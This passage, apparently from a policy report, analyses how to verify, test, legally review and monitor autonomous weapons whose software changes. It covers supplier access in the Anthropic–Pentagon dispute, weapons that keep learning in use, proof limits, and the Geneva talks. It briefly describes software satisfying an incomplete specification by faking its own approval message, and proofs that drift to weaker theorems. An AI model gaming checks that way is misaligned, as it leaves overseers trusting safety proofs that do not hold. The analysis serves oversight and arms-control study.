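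These cases mostly involve piloted drones and the systems that update them. No public evidence shows that an enemy has reprogrammed an autonomous weapon to attack the side that deployed it.

A weapon's supplier may have better access to its software than any enemy. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using its services, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. The government argued in court that Anthropic could disable its technology or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" during military operations if it felt the Pentagon was crossing the company's "red lines", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable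 risk’ to military* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had become concerned about continuing to give the company access to its "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure".

In an April filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company cannot see what the model is doing, has no technical ability to control it and has no kill switch. It added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

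Both sides were trying to win a lawsuit, and their dispute is about what a supplier could do, not a documented case of one tampering with a weapon. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the company cannot secretly change a model that the Pentagon is already using. The Pentagon would still have to test the model to find out how the company had trained it to behave before delivery. Corrections would also be slower, because the company could not repair a deployed model directly. The Pentagon would depend on the company to produce each new version and would have to install it itself.

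### Weapons that learn in use

A weapon might also change without anyone modifying its software. Most trained models learn only before deployment, and engineers then freeze their parameters. A designer could instead let the model keep learning in use, so that it adapts to new weather, terrain or enemy tactics. Digital signatures and hardware locks do not protect against bad changes of this kind, because the weapon's approved software makes them.

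Suppose a reusable drone watches a road and gives each vehicle's heat signature a score from 0 to 20. At take-off it treats any score within two points of 10 as an enemy lorry, so it accepts scores from 8 to 12. To keep up with the weather, it moves the centre of this range a tenth of the way towards the score of each new match. A column of heavy enemy lorries then drives past, each scoring 11.8. The distance between the centre and 11.8 is 1.8 at the start, and after n lorries it is

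1.8 × 0.9ⁿ.

After eight lorries the distance has shrunk to about 0.77. The centre is now just above 11, and the drone accepts scores up to just above 13. An ambulance that scores 13 would have been safe at take-off but now matches the profile.

The drone no longer accepts light lorries that score 8.5, although nobody broke into it and its code is unchanged. An enemy who understood how it learned could exploit this by sending a few heavy vehicles down the road first, so that the drone would ignore the light ones behind them.

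The designer could cap the learning. If the centre could never move more than half a point from 10, the drone would accept nothing above 12.5, and the ambulance would be safe. But the drone would adapt less well when the weather actually changed. The designer could instead let the software learn to fly or aim better while keeping the target profile fixed. Even then, learning to reach targets more reliably may have side effects, such as flying where the radio does not work.

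As a warning, Colijn and Podar imagine a self-adapting weapon that learns to attack the enemy's supply network and eventually moves on to civilian bridges and power plants. No public record documents a weapon that has changed its own targeting through learning in combat.

More than 100 companies can use real battlefield footage from Brave1 Dataroom, a Ukrainian data service, to train software that hunts enemy drones, according to a June 2026 post reproduced by Tom's Hardware. This training takes place away from the fighting. If the models stop learning before installation, every drone that receives the same version starts with the same model, and people decide when to replace it. If a thousand drones each kept learning from what their sensors recorded, each could become a slightly different weapon, and their commander would have to predict what each one would do.

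## Checking a weapon whose software changes

Suppose a manufacturer updates the software on an army's drones. The previous version waited for approval before every attack and did not attack ambulances, and the commander needs to know whether the new version does the same. Engineers can try to prove that it does from the code, or test it and count its failures. Lawyers have to decide whether it is still the weapon they reviewed. Other states may have a treaty with the drones' owner but no access to the code.

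### A check that no algorithm can always perform

The ideal tool would check any software update and determine whether the drone could ever fire without approval. Englert and colleagues proved that nobody can write such a tool, even for programs that run in linear time, meaning that for some number c they finish within cn + c steps on every input of n bits. No algorithm, even if given c, can decide for every such program whether some input makes it execute a given instruction.

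The proof relies on the halting problem. No algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a new program that takes any program's code, checks whether that program stops when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, the new program would stop if it ran forever and run forever if it stopped, which is impossible.

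Englert and colleagues turn every case of the halting problem into a question about a fast program. In a weapon, the instruction could be "fire without approval". Take any program B and any input y, and write drone software that stores both and reads its sensor data as a string of n bits:

1. Run B on y for n steps.
2. If B has stopped by then, fire without approval.
3. Otherwise, shut down.

This software takes linear time because it runs B for at most n steps. A long enough string of sensor data will make the drone fire if B eventually stops, and otherwise no string will. A tool that could always determine whether the drone might fire would therefore solve the halting problem.

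Suppose B stops after exactly a million steps. The drone is then harmless on every string shorter than a million bits, so testers who stopped at 999,999 bits would find nothing wrong. A tool that tried every string in turn would eventually find the fault. But if B never stops, the tool would search forever and never show that the drone is safe.

### Why proof is still possible

The theorem covers all possible programs, including deliberately baffling ones. Englert and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that must decide whether to release an engineer suspected of sabotaging the software for a railway switch. The robot must free her if the code is sound and hold her if it is malicious, but no algorithm can get this right every time. Weapons inspectors have an easier task because they can reject any program that arrives without a proof of safety. They will reject some harmless updates, but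 no dangerous one will get through as long as the proofs are sound and cover the right dangers.

Programmers can also write software that is easy to prove safe. If the firing instruction appears in only one place, directly after a check for valid approval, engineers mainly have to show that the program cannot reach that instruction without passing the check and that nothing else in the software can fake the approval. Giving every loop a maximum number of repetitions also helps, because the program then always stops.

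Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to a real drone, which has finite memory and so can be in only finitely many states. A tool could in principle check every state. But one kilobyte of memory can hold about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different patterns, so checking them all is impractical for most software, and engineers need proofs that cover many states at once.

Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial. They recommend requiring producers of intelligent machines to supply the software, a specification, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. They also fear that a government might use their theorem to excuse a war crime as "an unfortunate yet provably unavoidable exception". That would be a poor excuse, since the government could have refused software that came without a proof.

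### From helicopters to three million lines of proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets a specification. DARPA tried it on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, published by DARPA, lists quadcopters, helicopters and automobiles among them, and DARPA (2025) dates the practical use of these methods to a HACMS demonstration in 2016. The agency now has tools that it says can prove the absence of exploitable flaws in nearly all military systems. DARPA funded this work and is promoting it, but the more important limit is that the proofs concern whether an intruder can break into a vehicle and have no bearing on whether the vehicle would attack the right target.

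For years, the main obstacle to proving software correct was the amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original proof took about 20 person-years and that the proofs now run to some 200,000 lines, more than 20 for every line of code. Changes to the code create new things to prove, and Defense and Munitions reports that existing proofs also need rewriting whenever the code or specification changes. A later DARPA programme, described in *PROVERS*, aims to reduce this "proof repair workload". Proofs that take years would be impractical for a weapon whose software is updated weekly.

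AI has removed much of that obstacle within a year. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that a small language model had proved 52% of 660 important seL4 theorems, when the best earlier result on seL4 was 27%. By October, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The following month, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's agents had written over three million lines of proof that verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal down to individual machine instructions. If the same methods work on a drone's control code, a manufacturer could send a new proof with every update.

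### Proving the wrong thing

A proof covers only what its specification mentions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs about the 123 libraries cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of one kind of computer. They show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A drone could still destroy an ambulance while running software that meets this standard.

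Even a specification about firing can be too weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that a program can pass a benchmark for verified code by exploiting an incomplete specification. Suppose an army requires that a drone "never fires unless an approval message is in its memory". A program that writes the approval message itself would satisfy this requirement. The army would also have to specify that the message came from an authorised operator, concerned the target being fired on and had not expired.

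The specification may also change by accident. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project whose researchers wrote down the main theorems about a system of two tanks and used ChatGPT to look for proofs. The proof checker, Isabelle, accepted the finished work even though the work no longer fully matched the original task, a problem the paper calls "theory drift". A project can still pass its checks after someone weakens a theorem or adds a convenient assumption. In a drone, "never fires without approval" might become "never fires without approval while the radio link is working". The proof would be valid, but the drone could fire without approval as soon as an enemy jammed the link. An army can guard against this by writing the theorem itself and letting the manufacturer supply only the proof.

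Mistakes in the proof checker are a smaller worry. AI agents have found errors in the checker of Lean, a widely used proof language, as its creator reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which has its own proof of consistency, and users can run a proof through all of them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) still advises running some tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code.

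AI may also write the update. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). That reviewer may be as prone to automation bias as an operator who approves targets. A proof of a well-chosen theorem would give the reviewer a firmer basis for approval than thousands of lines of plausible code.

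Trained models are much harder to verify than control code because nobody can define "ambulance" exactly in terms of pixels, the way engineers can define "never fire outside this boundary". Researchers can sometimes prove that no small change in brightness would make a model classify one particular picture of an ambulance as a tank, but the proof does not cover other pictures. They also try to determine what a network has learned by examining its internal workings, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that these methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

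Engineers can work around part of this problem by putting a small, verified program between the model and the warhead. This guard would permit an attack only inside the search area, before the time limit and after any required approval. Its proof would not depend on the model's behaviour, so it would remain valid after engineers retrained the model. However, the guard would not catch the model mistaking a bus for a tank, and it would rely on the drone's estimate of its position, which jamming can shift by kilometres.

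### Three thousand trials

Since nobody can prove that a model recognises tanks correctly, engineers have to test it. Suppose a drone makes a serious mistake with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, testers need enough trials for this chance to fall to 5% at the limit:

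(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p.

For a limit of one in 1,000, n is 2,995. The table is calculated for ten-minute trials run continuously on a single test range.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7 months |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 57 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the one-in-1,000 limit to about 4,750. The bottom row matters for air defence because a system like Patriot may have so many chances to make a mistake that even a one-in-a-million error could occur within a month of war.

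These figures are also valid only if the trials resemble the fighting. Ford, in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, imagines tests in which the Harpy distinguishes military from civilian objects 98% of the time in dry, sunny weather. That result would be irrelevant at night or in rain or fog. Software that has learned to recognise tanks from pictures taken in woodland may miss them in a desert. If a drone has to work by day and by night, in three kinds of weather and on five kinds of terrain, there are 30 combinations. Testing each to the one-in-1,000 standard would take about 90,000 trials.

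An update can make all these results obsolete. Retraining adjusts numbers throughout a model, so an update meant to help it recognize tanks may also change how it classifies vehicles that look nothing like them. Suppose the old version mistook ten of 10,000 civilian vehicles for tanks, and all ten were tractors. The new version mistakes only five, but all five are ambulances. The error rate has halved, but a commander who has learned to keep the drone away from farms now needs to keep it away from hospitals.

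An army that updated its drones' software every week and tested each version to the one-in-1,000 standard would need to run about 18 trials an hour, day and night. Engineers can instead run thousands of stored pictures through a new model in minutes. But if they keep adjusting the model until it passes, it may work well only on those pictures. A simulator can generate new scenes, though only with the tricks and obstacles its makers thought to include.

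Some test results remain valid after an update. If the update changes only the recognition model and engineers can show that the radio and recall software are identical to the tested version, they do not need to repeat every test of those parts. A proof that the new model cannot affect those parts can help. Engineers still have to restart the tests of recognition, which an enemy has most reason to attack.

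### Tyres on tanks

At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts considered a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the discussion in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. They write that an army might have to update its weapons within hours, and would have to do so again as soon as the enemy changed its disguise.

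The danger to civilians comes from the repair, since the original fault only makes the weapon miss tanks. Engineers retrain the model on whatever pictures they have of tanks with tyres on them, and the new model may classify any large object covered in tyres as a tank. The weapon might then attack a lorry carrying scrap tyres or a barricade that residents have built across a road. Testers would need three weeks on the range described in the table above to rule out such mistakes at a rate of one in 1,000, but the army has only an afternoon.

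Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. According to McKee and Colclough, American reviewers ask whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. Reviewers also consider how the armed forces plan to use it and may recommend restrictions or training.

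The tyre update raises the question of when a changed weapon counts as a new one. Under US Army rules, modifying a weapon invalidates its original legal opinion if the change substantially alters the weapon's intended use or expected effects. A faster battery charger would not do that, but removing the need for human approval surely would. The tyre update falls between these two cases. The weapon is still meant to destroy tanks, but its effects may change because it may now hit different things. McKee and Colclough want the Army to decide when this kind of retraining calls for a new review.

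Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, would probably call for a new review. They argue that a weapon can become legally new when a software update changes how it selects or engages targets, or when the same software is used in a different environment or against a different class of target. They admit that the threshold is unsettled. They also offer legal advice to manufacturers, so they have an interest in frequent reviews, but their argument makes sense because a review of the old software can't establish that the updated version is lawful if the two would attack different things.

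### Advance approval, continuous review and frozen versions

An army could respond to the tyres in three main ways.

| Approach | What happens when the tyres appear | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | Engineers install a new model the same day if it stays within limits that lawyers have already approved | An unforeseen side effect falls within the limits |
| Continuous review | Lawyers near the front review each version, and headquarters checks it later | A hurried review misses something |
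| Frozen version | The weapon keeps missing the tanks until a full review is finished | The enemy's tanks get through |

McKee and Colclough suggest a version of advance approval in which headquarters reviews the basic weapon and legal staff in the theatre review modifications to it. To make this quick, headquarters would have to specify in the original review which changes are acceptable. For example, engineers might be allowed to add pictures of target types that the lawyers had already approved, but not to add new types or remove the need for human approval. Each new model would also have to pass a fixed set of tests on civilian vehicles.

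If each software update is allowed to raise the rate of mistakes by 5% compared with the previous version, 20 updates could multiply it by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. Reviewers should therefore compare every version with the one they originally approved. They should also add tests as the enemy's tactics change. For example, a test set would probably not include a lorry full of tyres if it was written before anyone thought of that tactic.

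Continuous review deals better with surprises because somebody looks at each change. Ford recommends reviewing a weapon before development, again before its first use, and periodically after that, using performance reports. Pump Court Chambers proposes that manufacturers log exactly what changed between versions, so that a state could review each new version quickly. McKee and Colclough propose that lawyers serving with units do preliminary reviews, and that a faster board at headquarters handle urgent cases.

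A lawyer reviewing an update at the front may have only an hour and a commander who badly wants the update. Ford advises that reviewers either have technical expertise or work with people who do, but a brigade may have neither. Performance reports are also scarce for munitions that explode on their targets. Reusable drones could provide better evidence if they ran the new model alongside the old one for a few days and recorded what it would have attacked, without letting it control the weapon. But the enemy may have changed its disguise by then.

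If the army freezes the software, the lawyers' opinion and the test results still apply to the version that is flying. That makes freezing the safest choice for civilians in the tyre scenario. Freezing would be less safe if the old model were the one attacking ambulances, because the army would need to fix it quickly. Even a frozen model can become less reliable as the battlefield changes. An army that is losing to tanks covered in tyres will also be tempted to break its own rule.

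It would probably be best to freeze some parts of the software and let others change. The guard that enforces the area, time limit and approval seldom needs to change, so an army could freeze it and require a full review and a new proof before altering it. The recognition model could change within limits that lawyers had approved in advance. Until testers had finished testing the new model, commanders could use it only where they had good reason to believe there were no civilians. The army could then update the model on the day the tyres appeared, but it could not immediately use the updated weapon in a town.

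### What inspectors can see

States that agree to limit autonomous weapons would want to check that the others comply. Inspectors of earlier weapons could often rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that inspectors under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles told types of missile apart by the neutrons each gave off. But a piloted drone and an autonomous one may have exactly the same hardware. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that even if a state let inspectors read the code, it could install a different version after they left. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that even clearly written software is hard to interpret, and that a state might deliberately obscure or encrypt its code.

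Hardware offers some clues about whether a drone is under human control. A drone with neither a cockpit nor a link to an operator, like those Ukraine examined after the Zaporizhzhia strike, must be acting without human control after launch. A link is weak evidence of human control, because the drone may be able to attack without using it. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) treats the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone has no autonomous capabilities. That may hold for drones that recognise targets by camera, but the Harpy was finding radars by itself in the early 1990s, long before such chips existed.

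Kallenborn suggests looking on the battlefield for evidence that a weapon acted autonomously. Weapons that react faster than any person could, or swarms of hundreds that adapt to events together, are unlikely to have an operator directing each attack. Investigators can also recover flight logs, images and software from wreckage. None of this is conclusive, since drones on pre-programmed routes can look like a coordinated swarm, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

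A treaty can do without inspections. Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the regulated weapons had no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) observe in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification, was notoriously violated, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Autonomous weapons may be closer to this case, because a state that cheated could gain a large advantage and would be hard to catch.

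### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose that inspectors stop looking for autonomy and ask for evidence that a person controlled each attack. They would ban autonomous weapons, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming missiles and shells. Remotely controlled weapons would remain legal, but their owners would have to keep tamper-proof records:

1. The control station records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands. Physical keys identify the operator and the commander responsible.
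2. A computer reduces this record to a short code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores the hash with the time of the order to attack.
4. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
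5. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the hashes. If they later doubt that a person controlled an attack, they ask for the full record and check that it still produces the same hash.

Suppose a drone fires at 14:03:12. If the console's box shows an order at 14:03:10 and the drone's box holds the matching hash, then the console sent an order before the shot and the two were in contact. If the order came at 14:03:15, it cannot have caused the shot. The state keeps its video secret until inspectors ask for it. Altmann suggests that they could wait for months, so that the video would no longer help an enemy, and could choose which attacks to check at random as well as on suspicion.

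Random checks could be quite effective. If a state carries out 1,000 attacks, 20 of them without human control, and inspectors examine 50 at random, they have about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the 20. With 150 checks, the chance rises to 96%. This assumes that the state has reported every attack and cannot fake a convincing record of human control for the 20.

A state might well be able to fake a record. The hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the computer sealed it, but not that the record was accurate when sealed. An officer could press a button while software chose the targets, and the glass boxes would show everything in the right order. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge the difficulty of proving that a particular person gave a command. They would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, but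 a video of someone's hands cannot show whether they made that judgement. The scheme is therefore better at detecting attacks with nobody at the controls than attacks that somebody approved without judging the target.

A state could also leave some weapons unregistered. Gubrud and Altmann reply that advanced autonomous weapons need large-scale development and testing, which would be hard to hide. This argument is less persuasive now than it was in 2013, because small drones now carry cheap computers. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets. If an unregistered drone destroyed itself in an attack, inspectors might not know which state to ask for a record.

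Altmann thinks the technology would be cheap and that political will is the main problem. He says researchers still need to study ways of cheating and work out rules for weapons that destroy themselves when they attack. He suggests that these weapons send the data to the control station just before impact. States may be reluctant to use even the powers a treaty gives them. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows one member to demand an inspection of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nobody has ever carried one out.

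Jamming is a more basic problem, because the scheme depends on a working link at the moment of attack. If a munition lost its link and attacked within limits its commander had set before launch, it could not produce the required record, even if the commander had been careful. Its owner could instead seal a record of the software version, target profile, area and time limit at launch. Inspectors could later compare the area and time limit with where and when the strike landed, but the record would contain no human decision about the target itself.

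## What governments require and propose

A munition with no radio link could meet most of what governments now require of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has a directive on such weapons, a US Senate committee has drafted a law, and government experts in Geneva have agreed on elements of an international instrument that does not exist yet. The table compares these three texts with the six conditions for full control.

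| Condition | Pentagon directive (2023) | Senate committee draft (June 2026) | Geneva rolling text (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The interface must show the system's status | Controllers must receive adequate monitoring data | Interfaces should be understandable |
| Prediction | Realistic testing, and attacks that stay within the intended time and area | Similar tests, required by law | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited |
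| Timely command | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | A way to intervene or terminate, and a manual fallback | Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism |
| Compliance | The weapon must stop or ask for instructions if it cannot keep to its limits | Fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control | No direct requirement |
| Exclusivity | Protection against tampering and hacking | None among the reported provisions | None |
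| Persistence | New tests after changes | A repository of failures and near misses | No significant change of mission by the weapon itself, and legal review of major modifications |

All three texts call for prediction, which armed forces can improve without a radio link. Only the Senate draft might require that an operator be able to stop an attack already under way.

### The Pentagon's directive

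Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive does not require a human in the loop and relies instead on making senior officials answer for each new type of weapon. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and a similar panel must approve them again before the armed forces field them.

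Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised guns that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need, which is when officials are most likely to want an untested weapon. Even with a waiver, lawyers must still review the weapon.

The panel decides whether the armed forces may have a type of weapon, and the commander decides on each attack. The panel could approve a radar-hunting munition that nobody can call back after launch if tests showed that it stayed within its area and time limits. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the commander's limits must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A munition without a communications link cannot get that input, so it must end the attack.

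The Pentagon wrote these rules and can change them. In June 2026 the president ordered it to revise the directive within 90 days, which put the deadline in September. In late July, Just Security was still using the 2023 text and argued that the directive's definitions needed updating but not an overhaul.

### The Senate committee's draft

An act of Congress would be harder to change. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which would write the directive's review process into law. The draft repeats the phrase about appropriate human judgment and then says more about what it involves. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to:

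- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

If these features have to work throughout an attack, the draft comes closer than the other two texts to requiring full control, and it would rule out any munition that loses its link on the way to the target. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy, so the committee may have meant only that the features must exist and work while the munition has a link.

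The draft also relies heavily on DOT&E, the Pentagon testing office that criticised the training of Patriot crews, to ensure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The draft proposes a repository for recording system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be one of its most useful provisions. It might have alerted the people who trained Patriot crews to the system's test failures, though someone would still have had to act on them.

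The committee would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to also ban AI from nuclear targeting. Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The text will bind the Pentagon only if both houses pass the same version and the president signs it, and Congress often drops provisions before then.

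### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With no statute on the matter, Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's suppliers, tried to set a limit by contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use the company's AI models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to such weapons because he thought current models were not reliable enough. He did not object to them on principle and thought they might one day prove important for national defence.

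Pentagon officials said they did not intend to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but they would not let a company decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Anthropic refused to give way. The government broke with the company and argued in court that Anthropic might tamper with its model during an operation.

Anthropic was concerned about prediction, because nobody can responsibly launch a weapon without knowing what its software will do. The government was concerned about exclusivity, because a supplier that can change a weapon's behaviour shares control of it. Both concerns are reasonable, but meeting one does not meet the other, since a model that the supplier can no longer change may still be unreliable.

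"Any lawful purpose" is also a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because the directive allows them after review. The Pentagon said it did not intend to build weapons without human involvement, but it could change its plans. A contract is a poor substitute for a law, though, because it binds one supplier and the Pentagon can buy from another. A statute with requirements like those in the Senate draft would apply no matter which company wrote the software.

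### The rolling text, clause by clause

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, worked for more than two years on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025 prohibits some weapons and uses outright, then lists measures by which states "should" ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". These measures contain most of the text's provisions on control, but the word "should" makes them weaker than the prohibitions.

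One clause prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. This is close to the condition of prediction. The ten-minute search for radars over open sea would probably satisfy the clause, but the six-hour search over a port town might not.

Under a related measure, states should restrict a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and number of its engagements, so that the people responsible for it can anticipate and control its effects. A careful commander would set these limits anyway. The text gives no figures, and fixed ones would hardly work, since an hour may be too long in a town but safe at sea. Without them, though, two commanders who set very different limits could both claim to have followed the measure.

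Under the next measure, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. The drone that learned to mistake an ambulance for a lorry could have kept the same search area and time limit while its target profile moved by about one point on a scale of 20. The text does not specify whether a target profile is a mission parameter or whether a one-point change is significant. The measure does not cover an officer who switches off the approval setting, because that is a human intervention. However, a separate clause calls on states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

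The clause on stopping a weapon can be met even if nobody is able to stop it. It asks that people be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A munition that has no radio but disarms itself after 30 minutes would satisfy the clause. Suppose that 12 minutes after launch, the commander learns that a column of refugees has entered the search area. The timer limits how long the refugees are in danger, but the commander cannot stop the munition from searching for targets for another 18 minutes.

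Another measure would confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Others deal with testing, training, automation bias and the investigation of incidents. The text has no measure for protecting a weapon against hackers, stolen keys or a supplier's hidden access. The omission is odd, because the 11 guiding principles the same group adopted in 2019 mention cyber-security against hacking and false data.

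Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the first five paragraphs on prohibitions largely repeat existing law. It wanted explicit bans on weapons that target people and on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. The complaint is fair for those paragraphs. A ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL adds little, because using them in breach of IHL is already illegal. The measures on control go further, since existing treaties neither require a commander to limit the number of engagements nor forbid a weapon from rewriting its own mission.

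### What was gone by September

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026 (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The UN's disarmament office lists another rolling text and two draft reports between the December version and the final report (UNODA, 2026). The table compares the December version with the final report on the points that delegations disputed.

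| Matter | December 2025 | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Covers what a system can do | Covers what a system "is capable of" doing |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Effects that nobody can anticipate or limit | Use prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Already missing from the July draft |
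| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without a person | No such limit |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Included | Left for later talks |
| Ethical considerations | Mentioned | Removed |
| Accountability | Stays with people | Stays with people |

Most of the lost provisions concerned prediction and persistence, which the December text had covered best. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records governments describing the losses a week later at a meeting to prepare for the treaty's Review Conference. Norway regretted that the report did not require a person to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets. Ireland was disappointed to lose legal reviews after modification, and France wanted experts to keep discussing both. No government that listed the losses mentioned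 the clause on deactivation, which suggests that some form of it survived.

Brazil, Norway, Ireland and Cuba also regretted that the report no longer mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, which Brazil said had been in all the earlier versions. The December text does not use these words, although its clauses on anticipating effects come close in meaning. The July draft did use them, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to preserve that draft. The requirement therefore grew stronger during the summer but was dropped in the last days of the talks.

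The need for consensus explains much of this. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair explained that he had deleted a whole paragraph because delegations could not agree on a verb. According to Austria, the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Some delegations also said that IHL had no agreed definition of predictability and reliability. The chair tried to keep these terms by explaining what they meant, but this did not work either.

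Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States said the group had simply run out of time on some subjects, including when and how to review modified weapons. Both may be right, because a delegation that objects late can leave no time for an answer.

The report did gain a clearer definition. On the last day, according to a UN transcript, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on its purpose or primary function. A drone with an autonomous mode therefore seems to count as an autonomous weapon even if its owner keeps that mode switched off. This definition suits weapons that can be made autonomous by changing their settings. The Pentagon's directive still defines semi-autonomous weapons by their intended use, yet the American delegation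 praised the new definition as flexible and clear.

Italy said that people exercise control "directly or indirectly" under the report, and those words may matter more in practice. Indirect control could include limits set before launch, so a government could say that a munition with no communications link was under human control because a commander had chosen its target profile and search area. That use of "control" is defensible for a short search of an empty sea, but the report no longer includes several clauses that would have helped to distinguish this case from an indefensible one.

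Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still called the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. So did the ICRC, Brazil, Norway and Cuba, all of which disliked the cuts. They were probably wise to settle for it, because the report is not binding and rejecting it would have meant giving up the only text that every military power at the talks had accepted.

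### The Review Conference of November 2026

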